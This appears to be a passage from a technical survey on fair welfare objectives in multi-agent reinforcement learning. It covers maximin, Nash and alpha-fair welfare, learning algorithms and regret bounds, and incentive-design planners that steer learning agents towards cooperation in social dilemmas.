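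In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind ran five studies in which participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started from unequal positions. The assistant could either prioritise the worst-off or maximise the group's total. Participants who did not know their own position chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who did, and more often cited fairness as their reason. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference. Participants who had not known their position were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning it.

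The options offered to participants probably explain much of the contrast between Weidinger and colleagues' results and those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Weidinger and colleagues offered no compromise, so anyone who wanted both a decent floor and a good average had to choose one extreme. People who favor helping the worst-off first may also accept some trades at their expense. Both sets of results fit a public that gives real but limited priority to the worst-off, which is closer to Nash welfare or a floor than to maximin.

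Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a planner to win votes instead of choosing a welfare function for it to maximize. Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. One "head" player always receives 10 coins, and the three "tail" players receive equal endowments of between 2 and 10 coins. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule called the redistribution mechanism then divides it among the players.

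The researchers compared their planner with three familiar rules. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. Each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so the game is a social dilemma, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution, which removes the dilemma but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, which favors the tail players at the head player's expense. If the tail players have 2 coins each and everyone contributes everything, the fund is 25.6 and each player gets 6.4, so the head player would have done better by keeping their 10 coins. In the experiment, head players' contributions did not rise under this rule.

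To build the planner, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find the mechanism that won the most votes from these virtual players. They tested it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The chance of getting a mechanism equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody had a reason to vote against their preference.

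| Rival mechanism | Share of votes for the trained mechanism |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Human referees, trained and paid by the vote | 63.3% |
| Mechanism trained on self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |

The winning mechanism mostly followed the liberal egalitarian rule, paying players for what they gave relative to what they had, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. It thus favoured the poor and punished free riders. No single function of the final returns would express this combination, because it depends on how players got those returns. The mechanism's lead over the plain liberal egalitarian rule was small and disappeared under the most unequal endowments, where the mechanism got 47.4% of the vote.

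A planner trained on the right objective can still fail if its model of human behaviour is wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner in the same way, except that the virtual players maximised their own returns. Under unequal endowments, this planner learned to pay mainly the three tail players, who hold a majority. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less.

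With votes, the planner also doesn't have to compare returns across people, because it only counts votes. But a vote doesn't show how much the voter stood to gain or lose. In the investment game, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged three to one, so majority rule tends to favour them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority in other settings. In the ten-agent test, nine agents would vote for the unequal outcome even if the alternative gave all ten 99.

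Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose letting participants vote on the objective. In their framework, Social Environment Design, participants report their preferences over a set of welfare functions, such as the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum. A voting rule combines these preferences into one objective, and the planner then changes the rules of the economy to raise it while the participants adapt. After a few tax periods, the participants vote again. Zhang and colleagues think this could address the tyranny of the majority, because the framework does not require majority rule. They present no experimental results.

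Their illustration is a game in which agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. The planner sets tax rates for three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Its objective, measured before tax, is η times the total number of apples collected plus (1 − η) times the number collected by the agent with the fewest. The example sets η by averaging the agents' selfishness scores instead of holding a vote, so the planner maximizes the total for a wholly selfish group and uses maximin for a wholly generous one. This average is a doubtful guide to how the agents would vote, since a selfish agent that collects few apples may well do better under maximin.

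With real ballots, averaging would also reward exaggeration. If three agents want η to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, honest reports give 0.5, but the first agent can lower the result to 0.43 by reporting 0. Zhang and colleagues leave open how far a voting rule could ensure honest reports. A standard remedy for a single number like η is to take the median. If each agent likes a value less the further it is from the agent's favourite, as in the conditions Hervé Moulin studied in 1980, no agent can gain by misreporting. The median here is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if the first agent reports 0.

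## Optimising a minimum over time

A planner that has chosen maximin still has to find a policy that achieves it when rewards arrive over many steps and partly by chance. The planner can add up rewards over agents, steps and chance events in any order and get the same total, but if it takes a minimum over agents instead of a sum, the order changes the answer and can change which policy looks best.

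### Three ways to take the minimum

Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 to one of two agents and 0 to the other. The smaller reward is 0 at every step, so the per-step minimums always add up to 0. But if the agents take turns receiving the 1 over T steps, with T even, each has a return of T/2, so the minimum return is T/2. A designer who tried to implement maximin by rewarding a learner with the smaller reward at each step would give it nothing to learn from, because taking turns and always favouring the same agent both score 0.

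Chance has a similar effect. Let a fair coin decide between returns of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Each agent expects 2.5, so the smallest expected return is 2.5. However the coin lands, though, one agent gets only 2, so the expected smallest return is 2. In general, with the same discounting throughout,

expected sum of per-step minimums ≤ expected smallest return ≤ smallest expected return.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the second inequality holds for every concave welfare function, including Nash welfare. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

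The per-step minimum makes sense if agents can't carry anything over from one step to the next, as with a supply of oxygen. Otherwise it needlessly penalises taking turns. The main disagreement is about the other two options.

Fan and colleagues want the planner to maximise expected welfare, so that a policy does not count as fair when every episode is unfair. A planner that averages each agent's returns before computing welfare would choose a coin toss for a single prize over giving both agents slightly less than half of it for certain, although the toss always leaves one agent with nothing. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi instead define all their fairness measures on expected returns, as do most papers in this area.

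Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the same rule as Kim and colleagues, based on whether the user cares about one run or many. A commuter with a monthly travel budget cares about the average over many trips, while one who must never be late cares about each trip. The same reasoning applies to agents. Repeating the coin toss shows how much the number of episodes matters when each agent's score is its average return over all the episodes it plays.

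| Episodes with the same two agents | Expected score of the worse-off agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 2.46 |

With the same agents and many independent episodes, luck evens out and the two quantities nearly agree. If every episode brings new agents, as when a hospital admits new patients, luck never evens out for any of them. So a planner should maximise the smallest expected return when the same agents keep playing and can wait for luck to even out, and the expected smallest return when each agent gets only one episode or a bad episode does lasting harm. The exception is a single indivisible prize. The expected smallest return is then 0 whether or not the planner tosses a coin to award it, so only the smallest expected return gives the planner a reason to toss.

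### Why the minimum doesn't split into steps

Most reinforcement learning relies on a recursion: the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The sum of returns fits this pattern. Add up the agents' rewards at each step, call the total R, and the best achievable sum W satisfies

W(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)] },

where s is the current state, a the joint action and s′ the next state. One number per state is enough. Whatever the agents have already received is a constant added to every option, so it cannot affect the choice.

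When the goal is to maximise a minimum over time, the best choice in a state can depend on what the agents have already received. In the concert game, maximin picks Stravinsky, at (2, 2), over Bach, at (4, 1). Suppose an earlier step has already given the second agent 3 and the first agent nothing. The totals become (2, 5) for Stravinsky and (4, 4) for Bach, so maximin picks Bach. The best choice has changed even though the state and the options are the same, so no single number attached to the state could have produced both answers.

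A good policy may therefore need randomness or memory. Over ten steps of the earlier game, which gives 1 to one agent at each step, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state yields (10, 0). Tossing a coin at every step gives each agent an expected 5, but the worse-off agent gets only about 3.77 on average, because the tosses rarely split evenly. Taking turns always gives both agents exactly 5, and the choice of action depends only on whether the step is odd or even. When chance affects who gains, the policy needs a record of what each agent has received.

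*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* restores the recursion by adding the accumulated rewards to the state. The best action does depend on those rewards when the goal is the welfare of realised returns, as the paper argues. But the paper's stated goal is the welfare of expected returns, and for that goal a central controller needs no memory if it randomises. Tracking the rewards also greatly enlarges the state space. If five agents each receive a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 100 steps, every original state may have to be combined with up to 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, sets of reward totals.

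Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, avoids listing the tallies. It is a variant of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state. It keeps a separate estimate for each agent, adds the reward that agent has received so far, and takes the action whose totals give the highest welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge. In two simulated environments, with Nash welfare as the goal, the method did better than fixed weights on the agents' rewards, mixtures of the policies that are best for each agent, and a version of itself without memory.

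Convergence does not guarantee the best possible result. Fan and colleagues prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable. Their proof turns each state into an item that the planner must give to one agent, so finding the best policy means solving a hard problem of dividing indivisible goods. The same construction shows that maximin is hard too. If two agents agree on the value of every item, maximising the smaller total means splitting a list of numbers as evenly as possible, a classic NP-hard problem. Taking each agent's expected total before taking the minimum removes the difficulty, because the planner can toss one coin and give everything to the winner, so that each agent expects exactly half.

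### The linear programme

If the planner can accept the smallest expected return as its goal, knows how the environment works and can choose every action, it can find the best policy exactly. The trick is to stop choosing the policy directly and choose instead how often each thing happens. Let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agents take joint action a in state s. Each agent's expected return is then a plain weighted sum, V_i = Σ f(s, a) r_i(s, a), and the problem becomes:

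- maximise z
- subject to V_i ≥ z for every agent i
- with the visits to each state equal to the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals from other steps
- and every f(s, a) at least 0.

The variable z rises until it equals the lowest V_i, which is its value at the solution. The problem is linear, so standard software can solve it. Dividing f(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in that state.

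If the game with one unit per step runs for ever with γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to the two actions, f_1 and f_2, add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since V_1 = f_1 and V_2 = f_2, the highest possible z is 5, which the policy reaches by picking each action half the time.

A planner who can only pay or tax learners cannot impose this policy, but the programme is still useful as a benchmark. Whatever the learners do, the resulting visits meet the constraints, so no incentive scheme can raise the smallest expected return, counted before payments, above the programme's z.

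The basic programme inherits maximin's indifference between (1, 5) and (1, 100). In 2014, Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, added a small share of the average, so that the planner maximises

min(V_1, …, V_n) + (ε/n)(V_1 + … + V_n),

with ε small and positive. They call this regularised maximin fairness. Its solution is always Pareto optimal, since a policy that gave some agent more and no agent less would have at least as high a minimum and a higher average, and would score higher.

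How small ε must be depends on the payoffs. In the concert game, the planner chooses Stravinsky until ε exceeds 2. In the ten-agent test, it stops choosing the poor outcome that maximin prefers once ε exceeds about 0.0001, because the outcomes' averages differ by 89 and their minimums by only 0.01. Setting ε = 0.001 just to break ties therefore gives the planner a different welfare function, and in this case a better one. The ε term also breaks ties differently from leximin. It rates (1, 4, 8) and (1, 5, 7) equally, while leximin prefers the second.

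### Solving it as a game

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the linear programme soon becomes too large. Zhang and Shah's alternative treats the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy. Its opponent chooses an agent, and the score is that agent's return plus the ε term. The opponent will always point at whoever is worst off, so the first player's best strategy is the maximin policy. The algorithm builds the game up gradually:

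1. Start with one agent and the policy that is best for it.
2. Solve this small game, which gives a mix of policies for one player and a set of weights on the agents for the other.
3. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum of returns. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because a weighted sum splits into steps. Add the policy if it improves on the current mix.
4. Find the agent that does worst under the current mix, and add it if it does worse than the value of the small game.
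5. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

The weights alone would not be enough. Suppose the only two policies yield (10, 0) and (0, 10). Any unequal weights favour one policy, and under equal weights the two tie. Only an equal mix of the two gives each agent an expected 5. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company whose engineers run into this problem when they raise the reward for serving neglected places and the system starts to neglect others.

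Zhang and Shah tested both methods on a factory problem in which agents share resources. With four agents and 20 resources, the linear programme took 22 minutes and reached a value of 250.6. The game method, which they ran with approximations, took 35 seconds and reached 239.9. They also compared the returns under the exact fair policy with those under the policy that maximises the sum:

| Agent | Maximising the sum | Regularised maximin |
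|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.4 | 250.6 |
| 2 | 184.2 | 250.6 |
| 3 | 290.7 | 250.6 |
| 4 | 444.1 | 250.6 |
| Total | 1,036.4 | 1,002.4 |

The worst-off agent's return more than doubles, and the total falls by only 3.3%. This loss is much smaller than the 20% in the concert game, probably because a factory can move resources between agents in small amounts. However, the factory result comes from only one problem.

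These results assume a central controller. If the best policy is random, the agents need to share the random draw, just as they needed a public coin for the concert. If each agent instead draws separately from its part of the policy, the value can be lower. Zhang and Shah show only that the value of the best decentralised policy lies between the value with separate draws and the centralised value.

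### Choosing among equilibria

Self-interested agents may also refuse to follow a maximin policy. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) address this by choosing only among correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

Each agent i has an estimate Q_i(s, a) of its return when the agents take joint action a in state s and follow the equilibrium afterwards. On reaching a state, the algorithm looks for a probability distribution over joint actions that satisfies the equilibrium conditions, which are linear. Many distributions usually satisfy them, so the algorithm uses a rule to select one. The utilitarian rule selects the equilibrium with the highest sum of the agents' expected Q-values. The egalitarian rule selects the one with the highest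 minimum across agents, which is found by solving another small linear programme of the "maximise z" kind. The algorithm then updates every Q_i towards agent i's reward plus the discounted value to that agent of the equilibrium selected in the next state. In the concert game, the utilitarian rule selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky.

But the egalitarian rule ignores rewards the agents have already received. If the second agent already has 3 when the concert choice comes up, the rule still compares (4, 1) with (2, 2) and selects Stravinsky, which leaves the first agent with a total of 2 when it could have had 4. So the method makes each remaining part of the game as equal as it can, which may not maximise the smallest return over the whole game. Adding past rewards to the state would not fix this unless the selection rule also counted them.

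In a report under the same title, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that the algorithm learned equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. They proved convergence only for certain variants, and only in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and common-interest games, where all agents want the same thing. The proofs therefore don't cover social dilemmas, which belong to neither class.

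### Learning when the environment is unknown

A planner that doesn't know how the environment works has to experiment, and worse-off agents bear some of the resulting loss. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss by regret, which is the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the policy used, summed over T episodes. One central learner chooses the actions, and n agents each receive their own reward, between 0 and 1, at every step. There are S states, A actions and H steps per episode.

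The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far. Before each episode, it picks the model and policy with the highest predicted welfare. It then runs the policy and narrows the set using the new data. If the prediction was accurate, the policy is good; otherwise, the learner learns something about the environment.

| Goal | Regret is at most about | No method can always beat |
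|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash (product) | nH^(n+1)S√(AT) | n(H/2)^n √(SAT) |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

All of these bounds grow with √T, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. For the minimum, the bound does not depend on the number of agents, because the error in the smallest return is never larger than the largest error in any agent's return. As far as the upper bounds show, optimising a minimum in this setting takes no more data than optimising a single agent's return, but it needs a different planning method.

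Regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of agents, but much of this growth comes from the scale on which Nash welfare is measured. A product of n returns can be as large as H^n, while the minimum can't exceed H. Divided by these maximums, the upper bounds on regret are nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for the minimum, so they differ only by a factor of n. The exponential growth is still an obstacle when good outcomes are far below the maximum. If no agent can get more than a tenth of H, the product is at most (H/10)^n, so an error that is small relative to H^n may exceed the best achievable product.

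Every goal becomes harder to optimise when several agents choose actions, because A is then the number of joint actions. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Mandal and Gan note that the regret therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents.

They also give a better bound for maximin, about HS√(AT), using a weaker measure of failure that adds up each agent's expected returns over all T episodes before taking the minimum. A learner that favours different agents in different episodes can do well on this measure and badly on the original one. The weaker measure suits a group of agents that stay for all the episodes, for the same reason that averaging over luck suits them. The algorithm pairs two learners. One improves the policy for the current weights on the agents, and the other moves weight towards agents that are behind.

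Maximin does well on regret, but Mandal and Gan favour Nash welfare because, up to rescalings that preserve its ranking, it is the only function that meets four axioms. The first three are Pareto optimality, anonymity, and a form of continuity under which some mixture of a better and a worse policy can match any policy ranked between them. The fourth is that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them.

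The theorem's case for Nash welfare depends mostly on that last axiom, which maximin and generalised Gini functions violate. Tripling the second agent's rewards in the concert game leaves the ratios unchanged, so the axiom requires the ranking of the two concerts to stay the same, but maximin then ranks Bach above Stravinsky. A planner who thinks the agents' return levels are comparable should want to switch to Bach, because the tripling leaves the first agent worse off than the second under Stravinsky. The theorem is therefore a good argument for Nash welfare only when the planner has no reliable way to compare the agents' scales.

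Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash policy gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy, where n is the number of agents, and that no better general guarantee exists. The guaranteed share falls from half with two agents to a tenth with ten, which gives the worst-off little protection.

### Smooth substitutes

Linear programmes and lists of states are infeasible when the policy is a large neural network. Such networks learn by gradient ascent, and the gradient of a minimum is the gradient of the worst-off agent's return alone. A step that helps this agent may make another agent the worst-off. The gradient then changes direction abruptly, and the learner can alternate between helping one and helping the other.

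A common remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth function close to it. One choice is the soft minimum,

−(1/β) log(e^(−βV_1) + … + e^(−βV_n)),

which lies below the true minimum by at most (log n)/β. Its gradient is a weighted average of all the agents' gradients, with weights proportional to e^(−βV_i). For returns of 2 and 3, the poorer agent gets 73% of the weight at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 10. Alpha-fair welfare works in a similar way, with weights proportional to V_i^(−α). The poorer agent then gets 69% at α = 2 and 98% at α = 10. A higher setting approximates maximin better and brings back the abrupt changes.

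Adding a positive constant to both returns leaves the soft minimum's weights unchanged but makes the alpha-fair weights more equal. At α = 10, adding 100 makes them almost equal, with 52% for the poorer agent. Alpha-fair methods often add a constant to keep returns positive, and a large constant makes the planner more utilitarian than one would expect from its α.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) build a learning method on these weights in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its objective is the alpha-fair welfare of ν + V_i, where ν is such a constant. The method first estimates each agent's advantage from a joint action, which is how much better the action is for that agent than its average outcome in that state. It then divides each advantage by (ν + V_i)^α, so that agents with high returns count for less, and adds up the results. The agents then change their policies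 one at a time in random order. Each takes into account the changes already made in that round, and a penalty keeps every change small.

Xu and colleagues prove that when the learner can compute these quantities exactly, welfare never falls from one round to the next and converges. They also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria, which here means that no agent could raise the shared welfare by changing its policy alone. This is a weak guarantee of fairness. In the concert game, the learner may stop at either "always Bach" or "always Stravinsky". Both are equilibria for every α, because if one agent switches alone, both get nothing.

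They tested two practical versions, with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, on Harvest, in which apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many, and Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples in total than the same algorithms trained on the plain sum, and shared them more equally, mostly more so at higher α. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier method for Nash welfare, which has no such guarantees, seemed to do better. The plots show variation within a moving window of training rather than between independent runs, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

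None of the tests comes close to maximin. At α = 1.5, an agent with half another's return gets only about 2.8 times as much weight. Even so, performance dropped markedly when α was above 1, and in one version the number of apples fell suddenly at 1.5. Xu and colleagues explain that the weights of the better-off agents shrink towards zero, so the whole group's learning depends on its worst learner. If that agent explores badly or gets stuck, the training signal becomes erratic for everyone. Smaller updates help only partly. The method also needs positive rewards and agents that see the full state, and it assumes that every agent is trying to maximise the group's welfare, which self-interested learners would need a reason to do.

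## Turning the objective into incentives

Self-interested agents may have no reason to follow the policy that maximises welfare. A planner that cannot choose their actions has to change their rewards so that they learn to follow it. Baumann and colleagues derived a rule for setting payments that accounts for how the learners will respond. They used it only to maximise the sum of the agents' rewards, but one change makes it work for maximin or Nash welfare.

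### Looking one learning step ahead

Let θ_i be the parameters of agent i's policy and φ the parameters of the planner's payment rule, which sets a payment to each agent for every joint action. V_i is still agent i's expected return from its own rewards, and B_i is the expected total of the payments it receives. V_i depends only on the agents' policies, while B_i also depends on φ.

This makes it hard for the planner to learn how to raise W = V_1 + … + V_N. Changing φ has no effect on W as long as the agents' policies stay the same, so gradient ascent on W gives the planner no direction in which to change its payments. A payment affects W only once the agents have learned from it.

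The solution is to predict what the agents will learn next. If each agent follows the gradient of its total reward, its next step is

Δθ_i = η_i ∇_i (V_i + B_i),

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to θ_i and η_i is the size of the agent's steps. The planner then maximises welfare as it will be after this step. For small steps,

W(θ + Δθ) ≈ W(θ) + Σ_i Δθ_i · ∇_i W.

On the right-hand side, φ appears only in Δθ_i, and there only through B_i. Differentiating with respect to φ gives the direction in which the planner should change its payments:

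Σ_i η_i ∇_φ(∇_i B_i) · ∇_i W.

For each agent, the first gradient term measures how changing the payments would redirect the agent's learning, and the second measures how much welfare rises when the agent's policy moves in a given direction. The planner raises a payment if doing so would push the agent's policy in a direction that increases welfare.

For example, suppose the planner pays agent i a bonus b_i each time it cooperates, and the agent directly adjusts p_i, its probability of cooperating. Its expected bonus is then B_i = b_i p_i, so each extra unit of b_i adds one unit to the agent's gradient. The planner therefore changes b_i in proportion to ∂W/∂p_i, the effect of agent i's cooperation on welfare.

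To use the rule, the planner must know that the agents use gradient ascent, and must know their policies and step sizes. If the agents hide their policies, Baumann and colleagues suggest estimating them from observed actions. They also subtract a small multiple of the size of the payments from the planner's objective, so that the planner doesn't pay more than it needs to.

### Replacing the sum

For another welfare function, the only part of the rule that changes is ∇_i W. By the chain rule,

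∇_i W = Σ_j (∂W/∂V_j) ∇_i V_j.

Each agent's return gets a weight equal to the rise in welfare from one more unit of that return. The sum of returns gives every agent a weight of 1, and alpha-fair welfare gives agent j a weight of V_j^(−α). Maximin gives the worst-off agent a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, so the planner judges every agent's behaviour only by its effect on the worst-off agent's return.

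In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the expected returns are

V_1 = 1 − p_1 + 3p_2

V_2 = 1 − p_2 + 3p_1.

Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 3. Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5. Their returns are 2.25 and 1.25, so the more cooperative agent is worse off. The table shows how strongly each welfare function favours raising each probability, with the weight on V_2 scaled to 1.

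| Welfare function | Weight on V_1 | Push on p_1 | Push on p_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | 0.56 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Alpha-fair, α = 2 | 0.31 | 2.69 | −0.07 |
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | −1 |

A utilitarian planner encourages both agents equally to cooperate. A maximin planner encourages the first agent to cooperate but discourages the second, because the second agent's cooperation lowers the smallest return. An alpha-fair planner also discourages the second agent from cooperating once α exceeds about 1.87.

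If the agents moved exactly as the maximin planner directed, they would both reach a probability of about 0.44, where each has a return of 1.875. The total return would rise from 3.5 to 3.75, because the first agent's extra cooperation outweighs what the second withdraws. Once their returns are equal, a small step that favours one agent makes the other the worst-off, so the pushes alternate between (3, −1) and (−1, 3). These average (1, 1), and both probabilities rise half as fast as they would if the planner maximised the sum. Both planners end at full cooperation, but under the utilitarian planner the more cooperative agent's return stays a full unit below the other's until that agent cooperates all the time.

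### What the planner achieved in three games

Baumann and colleagues tested the rule for the sum on three games, all with R = 3 and P = 1. In each game, two learning agents initially cooperated a quarter of the time and played 4,000 single-step episodes. The planner, a small neural network, could raise or lower each agent's reward by up to 3 per episode. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate at the end, averaged over ten runs.

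| | Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 4, S = 0) | Chicken (T = 3.5, S = 2) | Stag Hunt (T = 2, S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates returns from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

With the full planner, the agents' total return came within 1% of its maximum of 6 in every game. The planner first rewarded cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. Once the agents mostly cooperated, fining defection became cheaper, and the planner stopped paying for mutual cooperation. Its spending then fell towards zero because the agents rarely defected. In a ten-agent version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents also learned to cooperate when the planner was present and to defect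 when it was absent.

The result in Chicken matters more for maximin than for the sum. Without a planner, the total return was already 5.44, although the agents rarely both cooperated. Nearly all the runs must therefore have ended with one agent exploiting the other, with returns of about 3.5 and 2. Moving to mutual cooperation raised the total by about 10% but the smaller return by about 50%.

Whether cooperation lasts without the planner depends on the game. In this Stag Hunt, greed is −1, so an agent whose partner cooperates has no reason to defect. In the other two games, such an agent does have a reason to defect, and one or both agents drifted back to defection, though more slowly in Chicken, where greed is only 0.5.

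The last row shows how much the results depend on knowing the returns exactly. When the planner had to estimate them from sampled play, cooperation fell in all three games and the planner paid out four to eleven times as much per round.

A planner introduced after the agents have settled on defection will learn very slowly. These agents set their probability of cooperation, p_i, through an S-shaped function of θ_i, so a small change in θ_i moves p_i in proportion to p_i(1 − p_i). This factor enters the planner's rule twice, once for the effect of payments on learning and once for the effect of learning on welfare. As a result, the planner's signal is about 360 times weaker at p_i = 0.01 than at p_i = 0.25.

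### When the choice of function matters

Suppose the planner can transfer any amount between agents without loss and counts payments as part of their welfare. If the returns of N agents add up to S, the smallest return after transfers can be at most the average, S/N, and equal sharing reaches this limit. A maximin planner therefore wants the agents to maximise S, just as a utilitarian planner does. The same is true for Nash welfare, alpha-fair welfare and the generalised Gini function, because an equal split of any fixed total also maximises each of them.

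Equal sharing gives all agents the same reward, so they agree on the best behaviour, but they may still settle on something worse. The next table shows what an agent gets for cooperating and for defecting in Baumann and colleagues' three games when the two agents share the total reward equally.

| The other agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 or 2 | 3 or 2.75 | 3 or 1 |
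| defects | 2 or 1 | 2.75 or 1 | 1 or 1 |

With equal sharing, cooperation becomes dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, meaning that it gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other agent does. In the experiment's Stag Hunt, an agent that faces a defector gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects, so mutual defection is a weak equilibrium, in which neither agent gains or loses by switching alone. In general, equal sharing makes cooperation dominant in a social dilemma if (T + S)/2 is greater than P. The Stag Hunt used earlier, with T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, meets this condition, but the experiment's version has T = 2, which makes (T + S)/2 equal to P.

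The planner can break the tie by making a defector pay more than 1 to the agent it exploits. With a payment of 1.5, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1.5, instead of the 1 it would get by also defecting. Defecting against a cooperator earns only 0.5, so cooperation is dominant.

Redistribution can therefore solve this Stag Hunt, and the required payment was well within the planner's limit of 3. The average of 69.2% had a standard deviation of 45.3 points, consistent with seven runs near 99% and three near zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the most effective remedy in Stag Hunt is to change the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which redistribution cannot do for both agents at once. That may explain why the planner had trouble learning, but the failures don't show that solving the game requires outside money.

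Maximin and the sum lead to different choices again when part of each transfer is lost. In the concert game, where Bach gives (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives (2, 2), suppose that only a fraction k of each transfer reaches the second agent. If the agents choose Bach, the planner can raise the smaller return to 1 + 3k/(1 + k), which is more than 2 only if k is greater than one half. If more than half of every transfer is lost, a maximin planner goes back to Stravinsky, while a utilitarian planner stays with Bach and makes no transfer.

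The two goals can also disagree if the planner cannot share everything that matters to an agent. Suppose an agent in a group of five can produce 3 units of income through effort that is as bad for it as losing 1 unit. If the planner shares the income equally but cannot share the effort, the agent gets back only 0.6 units and stops working. Income taxes raise this problem on a larger scale. The goals can also disagree if payments are limited, if an agent would rather leave than share, or if the welfare function counts returns before payments.

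### Longer games

The one-step games are easy for the planner because every joint action has an immediate and visible result. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) tried the same rule on the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid picking up red and blue coins that appear one at a time. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces the other agent's reward by 2. Both agents gain if they take only their own colour, but they average 0 if they take every coin. The planner could add or subtract up to 1 from each agent's reward at every step, and had access to the learners' own estimates of value.

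In five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation was at least somewhat above the baseline, but it varied widely and was never complete. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes, and Baumann calls the training process brittle. In several runs, one learner did much better than the other. In one run, a learner's reward ended far below 0, which was worse than if both had grabbed every coin. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded or penalised agents for picking up coins of any colour, so that one agent collected more coins overall.

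A planner that maximises the sum does not score such an outcome as worse if the other agent gains as much as the first loses. A maximin planner would have put all its weight on the losing agent, so its objective would have rewarded correcting the imbalance. This would not have stabilised training, and might have made it less stable if the two agents kept alternating as the worst-off.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents MetaGrad, a different way for the planner to look ahead. The agents play, receive payments, update their policies and play again. The planner measures welfare in this new round and works backwards through the agents' updates to find how its earlier payments affected the result. It therefore learns from what the agents do after learning, whereas Baumann and colleagues' rule relies on an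 approximation around the agents' old policies. MetaGrad still needs access to the agents' policies and gradients, or to models that imitate their behaviour.

Yang and colleagues use Escape Room as one of their tests. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best total is 3 × 10 − 2 = 28. The planner must give each lever-puller slightly more than 1, and Yang and colleagues subtract these incentives from the total, which leaves about 26. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, the total after subtraction is about 40. MetaGrad reached both totals.

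Even in the smaller room, a planner trained by standard reinforcement learning failed in seven of its eight runs. Its reward in an episode contains no information about the payments it has just made, because the agents haven't learned from them yet. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. Yang and colleagues also report that Baumann and colleagues' method became numerically unstable when they extended it to games with several steps.

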